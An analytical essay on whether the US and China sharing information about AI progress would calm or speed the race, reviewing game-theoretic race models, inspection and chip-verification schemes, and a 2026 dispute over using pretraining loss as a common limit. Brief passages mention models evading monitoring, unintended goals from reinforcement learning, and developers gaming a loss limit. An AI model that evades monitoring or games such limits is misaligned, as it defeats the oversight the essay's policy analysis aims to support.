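If the United States and China exchanged reports about their AI work, each would learn about the other's capabilities and intentions, and these two kinds of knowledge can have opposite effects. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival is hostile at 0.3. If the first-strike advantage g and the loss from being left behind l are both 0.5, it holds back, because restraint is the better choice as long as that chance is no higher than 0.5. It then learns that the rival has almost caught up, so a short sprint would probably decide the race. If that raises g to 0.9, restraint is the better choice only up to 0.17, and the developer races even though it trusts its rival no less than before. If the same disclosure had also lowered its estimate of the chance of hostility to 0.1, it would have kept holding back.

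The main mathematical models of openness in technology races cover only openness about capability. They assume that everyone already knows how much each competitor would mind losing, so they leave out any benefit openness might have from revealing peaceful intentions.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a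 team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader can see how far ahead it is, and it lowers its safety just enough that the other team has nothing to gain by undercutting it. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4. To win, the follower would have to go below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it, while losing is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two evenly matched teams therefore take almost no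 precautions, however capable they are.

When μ is 2 and e is 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability. If the two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, the winner's safety is 0.95 when each team knows only its own capability and 0.1 when each knows both. Openness can also raise safety. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.75 under secrecy, but a leader who could see the gap would take every precaution. Which effect is larger on average depends on the numbers, as the table's last two rows show.

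Total ignorance is always the safest of the three, because a team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has little idea whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It doesn't describe today's developers well, since they test their models constantly and publish many of the scores, so their realistic choice is between the two lower rows.

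More competitors make openness more dangerous in this model. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the table rises to 67 percent, because the leader is more likely to have someone just behind it.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that choose safety levels in the same way, but luck also affects who wins. How much a lead improves the odds of winning depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

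In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publicly known capabilities are safer than private ones unless m is above about 6. Below that level, two close rivals who know they are close still have little reason to abandon their precautions, since a small gain in speed would hardly change their odds of winning. Openness also lets a weak state see that it is well behind, so it no longer takes risks in the hope that its rival is weak too.

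Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version probably fits AI better, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of its systems.

Several historical races illustrate the model. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that the space race was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American programme he had allowed to drift. In the missile race, by contrast, secrecy let the Americans believe they were far behind, and by 1961 they had built 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

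These cases fit the model but don't test it. Khrushchev's boasts did as much as secrecy to create fears of a missile gap, and South Africa's neighbours may have lacked the means to build a bomb regardless of what they knew. Sputnik does show that news of a rival's success can start a sprint when the rival is only slightly ahead.

The AI race may become more or less decisive over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the end, or when a new technology refines an existing one. So far, AI companies that fell a few months behind have often caught up, which suggests that small leads haven't mattered much. But a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI takes over most AI research. Developers might therefore do better to set up information exchanges now, while openness is more likely to calm the race, and to agree in advance on what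 they will stop publishing if the race becomes very close.

### When the side that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models when a state would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. Two states can see each other's level of knowledge, which rises by chance from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait. At level 3, it can use the technology with no risk of failure or disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states.

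Consider a one-step version of the decision facing a state that expects to lose if it waits. Suppose victory is worth 0, disaster is worth −1, and enmity is 0.6, so losing is worth −0.6. Using the technology now would bring victory 30 percent of the time and disaster 20 percent of the time. Otherwise it would do nothing, and the state would still lose. Waiting is worth −0.6 and gambling is worth −0.2 − (0.5 × 0.6), or −0.5, so the state gambles. If the chance of victory were only 5 percent, with the same chance of disaster, gambling would be worth −0.65 and the state would wait.

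The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that hates losing and is advanced enough to have a real chance of winning. If such a state catches up, it can become more cautious, because it may now win without taking the largest risks. Stafford and colleagues find that under these conditions a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the most dangerous race is a close one in which everyone's capability is known. The results differ largely because Armstrong's teams make a single choice, while Stafford's states can wait and learn. AI developers can wait too, but they will do so only if they expect the extra months to make their systems safer.

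Openness can also spread the technology itself. A leak could bring a developer that was hopelessly behind close enough to be tempted to gamble, or it could help one that was already tempted catch up, making it less likely to gamble. A leader that expects its secrets to leak has a reason to use its advantage quickly.

Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, a leader holds back from using its most powerful system if each use has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that to 16 percent, both sides use their most powerful systems straight away, and the overall risk rises. This is a reason to be careful about sharing small safety improvements for systems that nobody yet dares to use. It is a much weaker reason for secrecy about models that companies already sell, because those are in use whether or not anyone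 makes them safer.

### Is a long race worse than a fast one?

In the 2025 collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is. During that time, rivals can mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough and react accordingly. Kreps concludes that faster, more transparent progress could be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor and a former OpenAI policy researcher, objects that speed itself causes accidents.

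Both can be right, so the answer depends on which danger is greater. Suppose that each ambiguous year carries a 3 percent chance of a war or an act of sabotage. The risk is then about 17 percent over six years and 9 percent over three. If a careful six-year programme also carried a 5 percent chance of a serious accident, halving its length would reduce the total risk only if the accident risk stayed below about 13 percent. Nobody can estimate either figure well, but a developer that saved three years by dropping most of its testing could easily exceed that limit.

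The end of the ambiguous period might not be calm, either. A rival that knew superintelligence was six months away would have a stronger motive for a preventive attack than one still guessing.

Kreps's case for transparency doesn't depend on the case for speed. Developers could tell each other more about their progress without speeding it up, which would shorten the period of confusion without leaving less time for tests. Rapid progress without transparency would be the worst combination by either argument. The Hugging Face break-in is consistent with Brundage's worry, since OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests involved, though haste may not have been the reason.

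### What inspectors learn

Rivals seldom believe each other's reports unless they can check them. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring that reveals enough about a state's weapons to show it is keeping an agreement often reveals so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They traced this problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

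Iraq is the clearest example. UN inspectors there in the 1990s needed to visit sensitive sites, including some connected with Saddam Hussein's security. In early 1999, American reporters revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and that the information had helped choose targets for the December 1998 bombing. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it also had a legitimate reason to fear them.

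An AI developer could be in the same position. If inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal how to disable a country's data centres, that country would refuse them even if it did not intend to cheat.

AI makes the trade-off especially hard because an inspector might be able to take what they inspect. A model's weights, unlike a missile, fit on a small device, and a person may be able to memorise a training method. A map of a data centre's power and cooling systems would also be useful to a saboteur. MAIM depends on rivals watching each other's progress, so its supporters want developers to accept some of this exposure. AI also lies in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where inspectors need to see a great deal and would learn much beyond what they came to check.

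### Checking the chips without reading the secrets

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one way round the problem, in which inspectors check what AI chips have been used for without seeing the models. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint would change if the weights changed, but nobody could use it to reconstruct them. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched that record. They would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a secret data centre.

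Inspections can be less intrusive than they sound because inspectors can check a sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, whether the data centre has 30,000 chips or a million. This only works if the sample is truly random, the chips' records are hard to forge, and the inspectors know about all the chips. Sampling a country's declared data centres would not reveal forbidden work in an undeclared one.

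In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining six largely independent verification methods. Some use security features built into chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or properly tested. The methods that rely on people may matter most for algorithms and skipped safety tests, which leave few physical traces. But an employee of an authoritarian state would take an enormous risk by reporting either.

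From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international specialists developed equipment that could check a warhead's properties while showing inspectors only a yes or no. The warhead's owner had to be sure that the equipment was not collecting secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged it. Governments never put it into regular use. Monitoring devices for AI chips would raise the same suspicions. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, and they are unlikely to accept a monitor that American engineers designed alone. The United States and China would probably have to design one together, starting years before they needed it.

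Outside evaluators offer another way to limit what a rival learns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators with the same kind of access as an employee try to confirm or disprove them. The public sees the verdict on each claim but not the secrets the evaluators had access to. This is a sensible arrangement between American companies if the claims cover what rivals are worried about. Apollo Research warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. To be reassured, the Chinese government would also have to trust evaluators who work inside American companies under American law.

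### An AI cartel

If members of Vaynman and Volpe's proposed "AI cartel" kept military AI on separate hardware, inspectors could learn what they needed without examining a country's whole economy. Members could also refuse advanced chips or models to anyone who broke the rules.

Rivals have cooperated in this way before. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply in the 1960s, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and together they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivals don't have to be friends to form a cartel, but they do need a common interest in controlling a technology. The advanced chip industry also has few enough suppliers that they could enforce a rule if their governments agreed on one.

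Reaching an agreement is the hard part. The two most important members would be the United States, which restricts China's access to chips, and China, which is trying to stop depending on American ones. The organisation would enforce its rules mainly by restricting access to chips, which China already regards as a weapon against it. Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their best models, and a cartel can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Countries left out would have reason to think the members were protecting their profits.

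### The search for a shared measure

Any limit on AI development also needs a measure that rivals agree on. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). A model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The higher the probabilities it gives to the pieces that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A loss of 0.7 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if the next piece were one of two equally likely options.

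Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not propose where to set the first limit.

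To support the proposal, OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the recent one.

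The publication therefore gave rivals both kinds of information. They learned that OpenAI was improving its models much faster than before, which could frighten them into hurrying. They also saw OpenAI give up a secret, which was reassuring evidence about its intentions. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. The reassurance seems to have had some effect on at least one competitor. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thanked Pachocki and published Anthropic's loss curve in return.

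Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, nevertheless argued that loss would be a poor basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan's figures, which appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), show how much this can matter:

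| OpenAI model | Loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. OpenAI's data support this objection to such a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training.

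Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat to stay within the limit by adjusting training so that a model's loss looks worse without the model being any weaker. Even honest developers would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic says it has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further warning that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

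These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. The remaining disagreement is about which measurements to use, and each company has a stake in that choice. A developer that relies more on reinforcement learning would gain from a limit that ignored that kind of training. When a rival objects to a measurement, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has found a real flaw or is protecting its lead.

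Two companies' scores are difficult to compare even if both are honest. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are.

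Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but the companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI tested its models on material from its own code, which it doesn't share with competitors. A common test text would have to stay secret from every developer, because a model can easily predict text it was trained on. A neutral body would then have to run each company's models on it, including unreleased ones, and would become an attractive target for spies. Mowshowitz suggests an easier first step, having each company publish how its own scores change over time. That would reveal a sudden acceleration but wouldn't be enough to set a common limit.

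Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is probably closest to what rivals fear, but it is much harder than loss to check from outside. A developer could demonstrate its loss by letting a neutral tester run one model on one hidden text. To prove how much AI was speeding up its research, it would have to show the tester what its researchers and AI agents were working on and which methods had succeeded. A competitor would learn more from those records than from any score.
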